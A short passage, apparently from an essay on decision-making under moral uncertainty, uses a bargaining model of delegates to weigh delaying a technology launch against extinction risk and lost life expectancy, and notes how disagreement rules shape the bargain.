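In the worked case, the delegates could make a good bargain. Moving the launch from 8.8 years to 15 would shorten living people's life expectancy by only about 3% and lower the probability of catastrophe from 32% to 23%. In return for the delay, the delegates who want to prevent extinction might support faster trials of ordinary medicines. Unlike a weighted average of the two standards, this bargain wouldn't require anyone to decide how many life-years humanity's survival is worth.

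But the modeller still has to decide how many delegates each theory gets and what happens if they can't agree. Delegates who fear extinction have a weak bargaining position if failing to agree means launching today, and a strong one if it means never launching. Delegates who think no launch is legitimate without a public vote might refuse to trade at all.
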